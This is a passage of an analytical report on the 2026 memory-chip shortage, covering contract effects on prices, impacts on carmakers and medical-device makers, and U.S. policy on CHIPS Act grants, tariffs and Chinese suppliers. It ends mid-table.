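Cloud companies' own memory bills are evidence against the suggestion that they want this outcome. If memory accounts for 47% of the $957 billion that TrendForce expects nine large providers to invest in 2026, they are spending about $450 billion on it. Even if the prices they pay had only doubled, the increase would have cost them $225 billion, which would be a very expensive way to win business from gamers and small firms. Amazon has also had to raise the prices of its Echo speakers and Kindles,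 and Microsoft has had to raise the prices of its consoles. Even if cloud companies profit from customers who give up on owning hardware, they can still prefer cheap memory. Memory makers profit directly from high prices, so they don't need a plan to move people to the cloud.

### Where a surplus would go

Burke and colleagues fear that long-term agreements will stop consumers from getting cheap memory when the cycle turns down. The agreements could instead make consumer prices fall further in a downturn, because any surplus would be sold in the smaller market outside the agreements.

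Suppose makers produce 100 units of memory and AI companies suddenly want ten fewer. Suppose also that other buyers purchase about 0.5% more for each 1% fall in price (an elasticity of −0.5). Without contracts, the price has to fall until those buyers purchase 100 units instead of 90. It falls by 19%, to (90 ÷ 100)², or 81%, of the old price.

Now suppose contracts cover 60 units, and the ten unwanted units are not among them. The remaining buyers have to buy 40 units instead of 30. The price falls about 44%, to (30 ÷ 40)², or about 56%, of its old level.

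| Units under contract | Units other buyers start with | Price if AI companies want 10 fewer | Price if AI companies want 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | −19% | +27% |
| 50 | 40 | −36% | +78% |
| 60 | 30 | −44% | +125% |

The middle row is closest to the present market. IDC estimates that long-term agreements and AI orders already take about half of DRAM and NAND capacity, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). The last column may also explain why a modest increase in AI companies' orders can sharply raise prices for everyone else.

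Demand often responds less to price in the short run. With an elasticity of −0.2, the price would fall 41% without contracts and 76% with 60 units under contract. These declines are in the open-market price, and customers with price floors in their contracts could be paying much more.

IDC draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the agreements. It argues that weaker AI demand would do little to improve supplies for phones and PCs in the short term, because some contracts run until 2031, as La Rocco reports. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, likewise warns PC buyers not to expect much relief from an AI downturn. This is reasonable if AI companies take everything they have agreed to buy and cut no other purchases. But they would probably cancel their uncommitted purchases first, as Chinese cloud providers did in late 2026, and in that case the contracts would not keep the surplus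 from consumers.

The surplus could still take time to reach the shops. Server modules don't fit ordinary home PCs, so makers would have to put the DDR5 chips on different modules. Phones need LPDDR, which makers would have to produce instead of DDR5. Memory already in the wrong form might sit in warehouses for months, although the fabs could change what they make next.

### How makers could keep prices up

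If makers cut output by ten units when AI companies buy ten fewer, the open market still has 30 units and its price does not fall. Makers could easily make a 10% cut, since Micron made a much deeper one in 2023. They would also gain from it as a group, because in the example, selling 40 units on the open market brings in a quarter less revenue than selling 30.

But a maker that cuts output on its own can lose money. Suppose it supplies ten of the 40 units and cuts that to five. The open-market price rises 31%, and its rivals collect the higher price on all their sales, while its own revenue from that market falls 35%. It would save on materials, but those savings are small when prices are far above cost. Cuts become more likely as the price approaches cost, so unless makers colluded, they would probably let prices fall a long way before cutting.

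Makers could also convert production lines. They have already moved away from DDR4, and even that older type started at about €280 for 32 gigabytes in Germany in December 2026, according to Jakobi. They could move more wafers from DDR5 to HBM, which would reduce total output. That would work well if PC demand weakened and AI demand did not, but if AI companies cut orders, makers would find few buyers for the extra HBM.

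Makers could also follow Micron and stop selling to consumers. This would hurt consumers more if makers also refused to supply independent module companies, which could otherwise buy the surplus. A total refusal seems unlikely during a glut, when the chips would otherwise go unsold, and CXMT could take the customers. So far CXMT has charged high prices like everyone else, and Günsch reports a gross margin of nearly 90%. But at that margin, it could cut its prices by 80% and still charge about twice what its chips cost to make.

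Phone and PC companies may be slower than memory makers to bring back low prices. They have shifted their ranges towards expensive models and would have to design new cheap ones. IDC expects new memory capacity to go to AI and server customers first, and it forecasts a rebound in 2028 of only 4.0% for PCs and 3.1% for phones. Phone shipments would still be about 23% below their 2025 level. If component costs fall, companies might first take higher profits or add memory to phones without lowering the price.

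### How low would memory have to go?

In February, IDC analysts Popal and Jeronimo said memory prices were unlikely to return to their previous level, which would make phones under $100 "permanently uneconomical". Jitesh Ubrani, also of IDC, said the era of bargain PCs was over "for now", but he too thought a return to 2025 prices unlikely, according to Tom's Hardware's *IDC slashes 2026 PC shipment forecast amid memory shortages*.

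The table uses price scenarios from GF Securities to show what the DRAM alone would cost in a basic phone with 4 gigabytes and in a 32-gigabyte PC kit.

| | DRAM price per GB | Phone with 4 GB | PC kit with 32 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF Securities, 2027 | $16 | $64 | $512 |
| 2028, highest case | $12 | $48 | $384 |
| 2028, base case | $8 | $32 | $256 |
| 2028, lowest case | $4 | $16 | $128 |
| Rough production cost | $2 | $8 | $64 |

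At the 2027 price, a company can hardly sell a phone for less than $100, because the DRAM alone costs $64. At $4 per gigabyte it probably could, so it is too strong to say that such phones are gone "permanently" unless prices never fall that far again. PC builders would have to wait longer for the old prices. Even in the lowest case, the DRAM in a kit would cost more than the average complete kit did in August 2025. A $100 kit would need DRAM at around $3 per gigabyte or less, which is not far above the estimated production cost. Makers have sold DRAM at such prices before, but usually in a glut.

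IDC's forecasts have also changed too much within one year to support confident claims about the next decade. In February it expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027, but by December it expected no clear relief until the second half of 2028. In *Analysten vs. Hersteller* ("Analysts versus manufacturers"), Rißka found that almost every day in November analysts predicted prices would fall, while memory makers and large PC companies strongly disagreed. Rißka concluded that nobody could be certain about 2028.

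Jakobi notes that lower contract prices usually take several months to reach the shops. In TrendForce's base case, contract prices start falling in the first quarter of 2028, and retail prices would follow around the middle of that year. In its pessimistic case, contract prices fall from the last quarter of 2027, and shoppers could notice by spring 2028.

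## Which other industries are short of memory?

On 3 June 2026, nine American trade associations asked the Trump administration to act on a memory shortage they said could disrupt U.S. supply chains. Four represent cable, broadband and telecoms companies, two represent medical-device makers, two represent retailers and one represents carmakers. Since then, carmakers and their suppliers have reported much higher costs, but there is little evidence that a lack of memory has stopped production.

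NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026), an appeal from industry associations, lists higher costs for internet and telecoms networks among the effects that have "already begun to show themselves". For cars and medical devices, it mentions only "risks" to production and availability. It also mentions delays among federal contractors, especially small businesses. The letter contains no figures and names no company or product.

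### Why small buyers cannot easily switch

Memory is a small part of the cost of a car or a hospital scanner, but neither works without it. The makers of both buy far fewer chips than phone companies do and need the same chip for many years, first for production and then for repairs.

Changing the chip is slow and expensive. A DDR5 chip does not fit a circuit board designed for DDR4, and the processor must also support the new type, so the manufacturer may have to replace both the board and the processor. It then has to retest the product and, for a medical device, may also need a regulator's approval. The June letter asked for faster approval of such changes.

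Suppose the price of the memory in a product rises by $40, and a redesign that avoids the increase costs $500,000. A company that sells 2,000 patient monitors a year pays $80,000 more for memory each year, so the redesign takes more than six years to pay for itself. A phone company that sells 10 million units a year recovers the cost in about half a day. The monitor company will probably keep buying the old chip for as long as it can.

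### When makers stop producing older types

A memory maker that ends a product usually warns its customers and takes final orders. The monitor company then has to guess how many chips it will need for the rest of the monitor's life. For eight more years, it would need 16,000, and it would have to buy them while prices are unusually high. If each chip costs $50 instead of $10, the order costs $800,000 instead of $160,000. If the company orders too few, it will have to redesign the monitor anyway.

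Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all decided to leave DDR4 within one quarter, according to the plaintiffs in the California price-fixing lawsuit. By late November 2026, DDR4 cost about $5.34 per gigabit on the spot market, 42% more than its faster successor, DDR5, at about $3.77. Part of the difference may come from comparing an 8-gigabit chip with a 16-gigabit one, but a premium is also to be expected when supply shrinks faster than the number of products that still need DDR4.

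Micron still serves some customers with long-lived products. It has spent $2 billion modernising its fab in Manassas, Virginia, where the new lines started production in 2026, and says the fab will provide the continuity that carmakers need (Micron, 2026).

The Taiwanese makers Nanya and Winbond also sell older types, but they are too small to replace the three leaders. Together they earned 2.3% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up only slightly from the first. Nanya's revenue has risen sharply, mostly because prices rose. If both companies raised output by half, they would add a little over 1% to the world's supply, assuming their share of output is close to their share of revenue. That could be plenty for makers of monitors and factory controllers, who need few chips, but PC and television makers can bid for the same supply.

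### What carmakers and their suppliers have reported

New cars need much more memory than old ones. High-end models from Mercedes-Benz and BMW have 4–24 gigabytes, and self-driving features can raise the total to 70 gigabytes, according to ANI's *Memory Chip Rivals Target Automotive Industry Growth* (2026). Much of this memory is LPDDR, the type that phones and some AI servers use, so a carmaker that moves away from DDR4 to escape the shortage of older chips may have to compete with Apple and Nvidia for supply.

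The table shows what companies have reported so far. *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars* (Morales, 2026) is the source for BYD, NPR's *Tariffs, diesel and computer chips are driving up costs for automakers* (2026) for the three Detroit companies, and Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* (2026) for Bosch, the German car-parts maker.

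| Company | Reported in 2026 | Effect | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYD | July | Driver-assistance prices up 20% | The price to customers, not BYD's costs |
| GM | October | Up to $2bn in extra costs in 2026 | Materials, including chips, and diesel |
| Ford | October | About $2bn more than a year earlier | Commodities, memory and logistics |
| Stellantis | October | Higher memory prices, amount not given | |
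| Bosch | November | About €2bn in extra costs | DDR memory only |

The figures for GM and Ford include costs other than memory. GM had already given the same $2 billion maximum in April, when its finance chief cited aluminium, steel, transport and logistics, according to Bloomberg Government's *GM Warns ‘Across the Board’ Inflation to Put a Damper on Profit* (2026). Bosch's figure is the most useful because it covers only memory, though it is for the whole group, including power tools and household appliances.

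Bosch has also forecast how much more each car will cost to build in 2027. Its estimates include circuit boards and capacitors (small parts that store charge) as well as memory.

| Type of car | Extra cost in 2027 (yuan) | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil-fuel car with basic driver assistance | 2,000–3,000 | $300–450 |
| Electric car with some advanced driving features | 4,000–8,000 | $600–1,200 |
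| Car with a top Qualcomm cockpit chip and advanced driver assistance | 10,000–20,000 | $1,500–3,000 |
| Car with the highest specification throughout | 20,000–25,000 | $3,000–3,750 |

Even the extra cost in the second row would be hard for carmakers in China to absorb. The average new-energy car there sold for 154,000 yuan in October, and vehicle manufacturers' profit margin was 1.5% in the first half of the year. At that margin, a car sold at the average price earns about 2,300 yuan, so an extra 4,000 yuan would turn the profit into a loss unless the maker raised its price or cut other costs.

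The estimates for the most expensive cars are harder to explain by memory alone. GF Securities expects DRAM to reach $16 per gigabyte in 2027. At that price, the memory in a car with 70 gigabytes would cost $840 more than at $4 per gigabyte. That increase is within Bosch's range for an electric car with some advanced features, but far below $3,000. Top models may contain more memory, and carmakers may pay extra for chips that tolerate heat and vibration. Bosch also has to persuade carmakers to share its higher costs, so it has a reason to avoid low estimates.

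Yicai Global reports that customers outside cloud computing and AI were getting only 60–70% of the memory they requested. Their actual shortfall may be smaller, because companies that expect to receive less than they request may ask for more than they need. A company that needs 100 units but requests 150 would get between 90 and 105.

There is much less evidence of lost production. In March, *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips* (Tews, 2026) reported that the car industry had production delays that analysts compared to those of the pandemic. It did not name the analysts or the delayed carmakers, but it listed Tesla among the companies that had indicated since the start of the year that DRAM shortages would limit production. In October, GM, Ford and Stellantis told investors about higher costs, and NPR's account of their results mentions no production lost to memory shortages.

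Fiat did lose output in October, but possibly not because of the memory shortage. Its owner, Stellantis, blamed the lack of a part used in an engine control unit and said the problem could continue through December at two Italian plants, according to Sky TG24's *Stellantis, possibili stop a Mirafiori e Pomigliano per componenti* (2026) ("Stellantis: possible stoppages at Mirafiori and Pomigliano over components"). Stellantis did not say that the part was a memory chip.

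Other kinds of chips are scarce too. In November the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which makes basic parts such as diodes and transistors, said it was "totally oversubscribed" and that the car industry was suffering heavily. The head of STMicroelectronics said foundries and packaging companies were moving away from products for cars and industry, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). AI demand is partly responsible for those bottlenecks, but making more memory would not fix them.

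### Medical devices, telecoms, industry and defence

The shortage affects telecoms companies mainly through higher prices. Suppose a home router costs $40 to make, including $3 for memory. If memory prices quadruple, the router costs $9 more, or 22.5%, and a broadband company that gives routers to a million customers pays another $9 million. Network operators also buy switches and servers, which use more memory than routers. Higher costs for telecoms networks are among the effects already under way, according to the June letter.

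For medical devices, supply is a greater worry than price. The maker of a hospital scanner can absorb an extra $100 for memory, but it can't ship the scanner with a chip missing or quickly substitute one it hasn't tested. The two medical associations did not identify any device that had become unavailable. That is weak evidence that supplies are safe, because they may have kept quiet to protect companies that could lose orders by admitting to a shortage.

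Industrial equipment has a similar problem. A factory operator may run the same controller for 15 years and want an identical replacement when it breaks. Nexperia and STMicroelectronics have reported bottlenecks that affect industrial customers, but these involve chips other than memory.

The evidence on defence is weaker still. No defence association signed the June letter, and many of the federal contractors it mentions sell ordinary computers or networks. These contractors can lose money if they agreed to a fixed price before memory became expensive. Tews warns that weapons makers cannot outspend AI companies, but cites no delayed programme. U.S. law gives American defence contractors an advantage by letting the government put certain defence orders ahead of commercial ones, but the government can't force a factory in South Korea to do the same.

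### How this differs from 2021

The car-chip shortage of 2021 began when carmakers cancelled orders in spring 2020, as the pandemic closed their plants, and chipmakers sold the capacity to electronics companies. Car sales recovered sooner than carmakers had expected, and they had to wait for chips. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would reduce the industry's production that year by 7.7 million vehicles and its revenue by $210 billion.

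Toyota had required suppliers to keep two to six months' worth of chips, which helped it keep its plants running longer than most rivals, but it still cut production sharply in September 2021. Stock works well against a short interruption. Even six months' worth would run out in a memory shortage that lasts through 2027, although that might be enough time to redesign a product or find another supplier.

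Some carmakers still seem to be applying this lesson. On 11 August 2026, GM disclosed a purchasing facility of up to $4.5 billion with Procura Auto Parts to secure important components, according to Insider Monkey's *General Motors Company (GM) Spends $4.5B on Chips*. Despite the title, the $4.5 billion is a limit, not the amount spent, and it is unclear how much of it is for memory.

Carmakers also learned to deal directly with chipmakers instead of leaving their parts suppliers to find chips, a lesson that applies well to memory. Ford announced a partnership with the foundry GlobalFoundries in November 2021, and GM reserved capacity there in 2023.

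In 2021, however, carmakers competed for chips mostly with makers of phones, PCs and consoles, whereas now they compete with cloud providers. TrendForce's forecasts imply that nine of these providers will spend about $450 billion on memory in 2026. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites a projection that data centres will take roughly 70% of the world's memory output that year.

A carmaker can often afford to pay more for a single memory chip than an AI company can, although Tews concludes that scarce memory will go to the AI companies because they can pay the most. They do have larger total budgets. But if a car contains $150 of memory and sells for $2,000 more than it costs to build, the carmaker would be better off paying over $2,000 for the memory than leaving the car unfinished. No cloud provider would pay that much for the same memory. A carmaker can still fail to get the chip if the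 supply is already under contract or the chipmaker has stopped producing that type. Where the chips exist, the shortage should raise carmakers' costs rather than idle their plants, and that is mostly what companies have reported so far. Makers of cheap routers and simple industrial devices cannot bid nearly as high, because they earn so little on each unit.

### Can these industries get agreements of their own?

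Large companies in the car industry have been able to sign memory supply agreements with Micron. Micron announced one with GM on 1 July 2026, covering LPDDR, the type of flash storage used in phones, and NOR flash, which holds the code that starts a device. It announced an agreement with Ford on 6 July, and on 16 July it named seven automotive suppliers with agreements, Qualcomm, Visteon, Harman, Joynext, Denso, Astemo and Hyundai Mobis. These nine companies match the nine car-industry agreements among the 16 agreements Micron reported in June, so Micron has identified this whole group, although it has kept its largest customers' names secret.

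The suppliers matter as much as the carmakers because most memory enters a car inside a finished part, such as a display or a driver-assistance computer. Bosch is not one of the nine. Wu Yongqiao, who runs Bosch's intelligent-driving business in China, told a conference that Samsung, Micron and CXMT charge the same prices for car-grade DDR worldwide and that "no one can negotiate".

Micron has not disclosed the prices or volumes in its agreements with carmakers. The agreements generally last three years, so those signed in mid-2026 would end around mid-2029. A car model may stay in production for seven years and need spare parts for another ten. GM and Ford have therefore secured memory for the worst of the expected shortage, but not for the full life of the cars they are designing now.

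A take-or-pay clause costs a carmaker little compared with what it could lose in a shortage. Suppose a company commits to $150 of memory for each of a million cars a year, then sells only 800,000. It pays $30 million for memory it doesn't need. If it had no agreement and a shortage stopped it from building 200,000 cars, each of which would have sold for $2,000 above its cost, it would lose $400 million. A cloud provider takes a much bigger risk with the same clause, because memory is nearly half of its capital spending.

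Smaller companies have far less to offer a memory maker. The monitor company in the earlier example buys 2,000 chips a year, too few to justify negotiating a separate contract or reserving part of a production line. It would normally buy through a distributor, which could combine many small orders into one commitment. But the distributor would then have to pay for any chips its customers no longer wanted, so it would probably ask them for deposits or orders they could not cancel.

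## What does the shortage mean for U.S. supply-chain resilience?

The United States uses far more memory than it makes and gets almost all of the rest from Asia. Federal money is helping Micron and SK hynix build American plants, but most of the new output will arrive in 2028 or later, when the world may have too much memory.

### How much memory the country makes

Micron is the only company that makes memory chips on a large scale in the United States. In July 2026, CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* put the American share of Micron's production at less than 2% and said that public money should help raise it to 10% within a decade. In 2024 the Commerce Department gave the same figures for the American share of the world's advanced memory production, which fits Micron's plans better. Micron aims to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States, which would be about 9%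 of the world total based on its 23.3% share of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

The United States consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation that President Donald Trump signed on 14 January. If it also consumes a quarter of the world's memory, the planned fabs, making 10% of world supply, would cover 40% of American demand, up from at most 8% today. But the country probably uses more than a quarter of all memory, because many of the largest AI data centres are there. If it uses half, the planned fabs would cover only 20% of its demand.

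| Place | Main memory production |
|---|---|
| South Korea | Most DRAM from Samsung and SK hynix, including HBM, and much of their NAND |
| Taiwan | Much of Micron's DRAM, and DRAM from Nanya and Winbond |
| Japan | DRAM from Micron, NAND from Kioxia and SanDisk |
| Singapore | NAND from Micron |
| China | CXMT and YMTC, DRAM and NAND from SK hynix, NAND from Samsung |
| United States | DRAM from Micron in Virginia |

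The United States depends most on South Korea for memory chips. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that, according to the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR), two Korean companies, evidently Samsung and SK hynix, hold more than 70% of the DRAM market and account for 51% of NAND sales. The DRAM figure is probably out of date, since their combined share was about 64% in the second quarter of 2026.

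New American fabs would reduce this dependence but not end it. Micron packages most of its chips in Asia, so a chip made in Idaho could cross the Pacific twice before reaching an American server. Charles Wessner, an adviser to the same CSIS programme as Howell, asked Congress in April to support more packaging in the United States (Wessner (2026), in *Computing Power and Competition*).

### What the CHIPS Act is paying for

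The CHIPS Act of 2022 created a fund of about $50 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion for factories. CSIS lists the amounts for Idaho, New York and Indiana.

| Project | Grant | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, two fabs in Idaho and one in New York | More than $6bn | New DRAM capacity |
| Micron, Manassas, Virginia | Up to $275m | Newer lines for cars and other long-lived products |
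| SK hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | More than $450m | HBM packaging and research |

SK hynix's $4 billion Indiana plant will stack DRAM dies made at the company's fabs in South Korea, and will not make any DRAM wafers itself. The company plans to start mass production there in the second half of 2029. If shipments from South Korea stopped, the plant would soon run out of dies.

The law restricts grant recipients from expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years and forbids them to spend the money on share buybacks. The Commerce Department pays the grants as companies reach agreed milestones. Its 2023 rules for applicants also said that companies with large grants should share part of any unexpectedly high profits with the government. Such a clause would be valuable now, because Micron's free cash flow in one quarter of 2026 was about five times its total grants.

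The law does not require a company to sell its output to American customers, or to make the types of memory that hospitals and carmakers need. Micron could therefore promise most of the DRAM from Idaho to cloud providers. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio has pressed the Commerce Department to prioritize American demand in its dealings with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix.

### Tax credits and permits

The 48D tax credit is worth much more than the grants. In 2025, Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of the cost of a chip factory and its tools. For a $20 billion factory, the credit would be $7 billion, more than all of Micron's grants combined.

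SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, asked for an extension of the credit in a letter to four cabinet secretaries on 1 July, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026). Under the law at the time, companies had to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. SEMI also wants the credit to cover chip design, materials and packaging. Wessner likewise recommends keeping the credit and perhaps expanding it, partly to counter Chinese subsidies.

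The main argument against a larger credit is that memory makers no longer need help to pay for fabs. SEMI itself expects spending on equipment for large-wafer memory fabs to rise 29% in 2026, to $52 billion. The credit can still influence where a company builds, because an American fab usually costs more than an Asian one. But the deadline has the side effect of rewarding companies for breaking ground in 2026, at or near the top of a boom, even if they would otherwise have waited.

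Faster permits cost the government much less. Micron chose its New York site in October 2022 and did not break ground until 2026, partly because of environmental reviews. SEMI and Wessner both want quicker and more consistent approvals. But fabs use a great deal of water, power and hazardous chemicals, so a careless review could harm people nearby. Faster approval also would not relieve the shortages of workers and machines.

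SEMI's least convincing proposal is a tax credit for people who buy electronics. Memory makers cannot quickly produce much more memory, so a $50 credit for every laptop buyer would mostly give buyers more money to bid for the same chips. Much of that money would end up with memory makers, whose industry SEMI represents.

### Is there a tariff on memory?

As of early December 2026, the United States had no general tariff aimed at memory chips, but it had raised its duty on Chinese semiconductors, including memory, to 50% in January 2025. The newer measures use Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties in response to unfair foreign practices.

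| Measure | Status | Rate | Memory chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232, first phase | In force since 15 January 2026 | 25% | Not on the list |
| Section 232, second phase | In preparation | Not announced | Possible |
| Section 301, forced labour | In force since 24 July 2026 | 10–12.5% | Unclear |
| Section 301, excess capacity | Hearing on 25 January 2027 | Up to 15% for South Korea, perhaps 25% | Draft exempts at least some semiconductors |

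The January proclamation describes its target as a "very narrow category" of chips. The tariff applies only to logic chips within certain limits of performance and memory bandwidth, and to products that contain them (Stan (2026), *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). A covered AI processor can have HBM in its package, but the tariff exempts processors for American data centres. Because of that exemption, $143.2 billion of computer imports largely escaped the tariff in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao (2026), *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). The Commerce Department had to report to Trump on the data-centre market by 1 July, and the report was still unpublished in late August.

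The proclamation also describes a second phase with broader tariffs and relief for companies that invest in American production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on 2 September that the administration was preparing such a policy and said that companies producing in the United States would pay no tariffs, according to Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026). On 4 December, Trump threatened companies without American plants with tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, but the threat did not change any rates.

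The excess-capacity case is further along. On 25 November, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had harmed American commerce by supporting too much manufacturing capacity. Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026) reports that the proposed duties would take effect only after the January hearing.

Korean news outlets describe the chip exemption slightly differently. *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* ("Chips and cars left out of the new tariffs") (안, 2026) lists semiconductors in general among the exempt goods, while iNews24 describes an exemption for chips already subject to the Section 232 tariff. Ordinary memory is not yet subject to that tariff, so it could face the new duty if the narrower description is correct.

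A memory tariff would give Samsung and SK hynix a reason to build in the United States. But new fabs take years to build, and until they open, American buyers would have few untaxed alternatives. The 16 chips in a 32-gigabyte kit cost $768 at September's contract price, so a 25% tariff would add $192. Americans would probably pay most of the tariff, because memory is scarce and sellers could offer the same chips to buyers elsewhere.

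A tariff on loose chips alone would also favour foreign server factories, which could install untaxed memory before shipping the finished servers. Taxing the servers too would remove that advantage but cost more. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, estimates that ending the data-centre exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year. Its members would pay much of the tariff, so they have an interest in a high estimate.

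The rules for tariff relief could matter as much as the tariff rate. Samsung's plants in Texas do not make memory, and SK hynix's plant in Indiana will only package it. If these plants don't count as memory production, the tariff would mainly help Micron, as long as Micron could still import the chips it makes in Asia duty-free.

Apart from tariffs, a patent case could also restrict memory imports. The U.S. International Trade Commission is investigating a complaint by the Californian company Netlist and could ban some imported DDR5 server memory and HBM (Hsiao (2026), in *As Trump pushes chips onshore, Netlist's ITC memory bid could keep Samsung*).

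### Should Americans buy Chinese memory?

American law lets private companies buy memory from CXMT and YMTC. It mainly restricts sales to the two makers and government purchases from them.

| Rule | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's 1260H list of companies linked to China's military | Both | Limits Pentagon contracts and warns other buyers |
| Commerce Department's Entity List | YMTC, since 2022 | Suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology |
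| Export rule on advanced chip production | CXMT | Suppliers need a licence for certain tools and parts |
| Federal purchasing law passed in 2022 | Both | Restricts federal purchases of electronics with their chips from December 2027 |

These rules could change quickly. The Pentagon removed both companies from its list in February 2026 and soon put them back. The government has held off on adding CXMT to the Entity List, according to a Reuters report cited by AppleMagazine.

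The shortage has made American companies more interested in Chinese chips. Liu (2026) reported in June that Corsair, HP and Dell were adopting Chinese-made DDR5 (*Chinese memory brands ditch Samsung and Micron for homegrown CXMT and YMTC*). Apple has argued for limited use of Chinese memory and wants assurances against future sanctions (Akhter, 2026, *The True Cost of Cheap Chips*). A phone company can spend months testing a new supplier's chips, and a ban soon afterwards would waste that work.

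In July, the chair of the House committee on China and several other lawmakers asked Lutnick to ban imports of Chinese memory and persuade allies to do the same (Shilov (2026), in *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*).

In November, Williams (2026) wrote in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that companies have to weigh short-term needs against longer-term considerations. Her July analysis for CSIS named cybersecurity and supply-chain security among the concerns. The cybersecurity risk depends on the product. A DRAM chip holds data briefly and has no internet connection of its own, so using one to spy would be difficult. A solid-state drive is more worrying because it contains a controller that runs its own software and handles everything the user saves.

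Dependence on Chinese memory is the more likely problem. In October 2025, China blocked exports from a Chinese plant owned by Nexperia, and Honda had to cut production in North America. China could also block memory exports if American companies came to rely on them. According to testimony published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, state money and orders to "buy Chinese" help China's makers of basic chips win customers from Western companies. If CXMT won DRAM customers this way, Micron could lose some of the sales it needs to support its new fabs.

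ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* proposes a compromise in which American companies would use Chinese memory only in products they sell in China. It argues that this would also lower prices for American companies and consumers. The compromise would keep the chips out of American homes and offices, but it might not lower prices much during a shortage. If Apple buys 20 units from CXMT, CXMT has 20 fewer to sell to Chinese phone makers, which would then have to buy more from Samsung or Micron. Total supply would grow only if Apple's orders led CXMT to expand faster, which is unlikely while export controls on tools limit CXMT's growth more than a lack of customers does.

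Chinese suppliers cannot yet do much to ease the HBM shortage either. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker produces it in volume.

### Getting scarce chips to hospitals and carmakers

The trade associations that wrote to the administration in June also asked it to ensure that some existing capacity goes to companies selling to consumers. The government could order makers to serve critical industries first. If American plants build 10 million vehicles a year with 16 gigabytes of DRAM each, they need about 1.3 billion gigabits, or 0.3% of the roughly 400 billion that the industry ships. Medical devices need far less. Meeting these industries' full demand would therefore take very little memory from other buyers.

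It would be hard to decide which buyers count as critical, since every industry that pays high prices would apply. Washington also has little power over fabs in South Korea or Taiwan. Memory makers argue that intervening in prices or production could distort the market and worsen the shortage. That is a good objection to price controls, but a weak one to a small reserve for medical devices. Carmakers have less need for such a reserve because they can usually outbid cloud providers.

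A stockpile would help in a sudden interruption, such as an earthquake or a blockade. Half a year's DRAM for those 10 million vehicles would be 80 million gigabytes. That would cost about $1.3 billion at the $16 per gigabyte that GF Securities expects in 2027, or $320 million in the firm's lowest price scenario for 2028. The government would do better to wait for low prices, when its purchases would also help the memory makers a little.

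A national stockpile could easily hold the wrong chips. A carmaker whose new models need LPDDR5 can't use DDR4, for example. Paying manufacturers to keep larger stocks of the parts they already use would avoid this problem, though the government would have to check that they didn't sell the extra stock when prices rose.

Public money could also help small companies combine their orders. If 500 makers of medical and industrial equipment each need 2,000 chips a year, they might sign a joint three-year contract for a million chips a year, with a price floor of $30 a chip. If the market price then fell to $10, members would together pay $20 million a year more than the market price, and some would want to leave. A public guarantee for half of that loss would cost up to $10 million a year. The scheme would work only for companies that could agree on a few types of chip.

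### Allies or rivals?

SEMI recommends trade agreements with allies to increase the world's supply of memory and the materials that go into it. *Taking on the World's Factory*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo on older types of chip, makes a similar case for working with Indo-Pacific partners to build up production outside China. Allies already have the engineers and suppliers, so they can usually add capacity sooner than the United States. The drawback is that production would stay concentrated near China and North Korea.

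U.S. policy currently treats the same investment as both helpful and harmful. Findings from the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative cite a planned group of fabs in south-western South Korea as an example of government-backed excess capacity. The Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said such projects were "not responding to actual demand" (Lee, 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*). The Korean government replies that companies decide what to build based on market demand.

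The South Korean government plans to spend 6 trillion won on the site over four years, according to iNews24. That is less than 1% of the planned 800 trillion won investment, though the figure excludes the government's tax credits. A Korean industry source told the outlet that memory is scarce and makers need to expand. Both sides could be right, because memory is scarce now but the fabs might open during a glut. In the meantime, duties on Korean goods would not bring American buyers more memory. Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings* that the proposed tariffs would hurt American efforts to solve global excess capacity.

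Export controls have caused a more direct conflict. Solidigm, SK hynix's flash-memory subsidiary, planned to invest about $45 billion in two NAND plants in Marcy, New York. SK hynix expected sales from an expanded plant in Dalian, China, to help pay for them, but it needed U.S. licences to send more American-made tools there. Washington did not grant the licences, and Solidigm cancelled the New York plants. Withholding the licences may have kept some capacity out of China, but it also cost the United States an investment several times as large as all its CHIPS Act grants for memory.

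### Planning without knowing what the cycle will do

Government support often begins during a shortage but produces chips much later. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in the summer of 2022, partly in response to the pandemic chip shortage. By early 2023 there was a glut of memory, and Micron's first new Idaho fab fell behind schedule. The fab should now open in time for what may be the worst year of the present shortage, but that timing is largely luck.

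A tax credit lowers the cost of building a fab but does little to keep it running. Suppose a chip costs $2.50 to make in the United States, of which $1.50 is cash cost and $1.00 is its share of the building and tools. A 35% credit reduces the $1.00 to $0.65 but leaves the cash cost at $1.50.

| Market price | Profit without the credit | Profit with the credit | Does it pay to keep running? |
|---|---|---|---|
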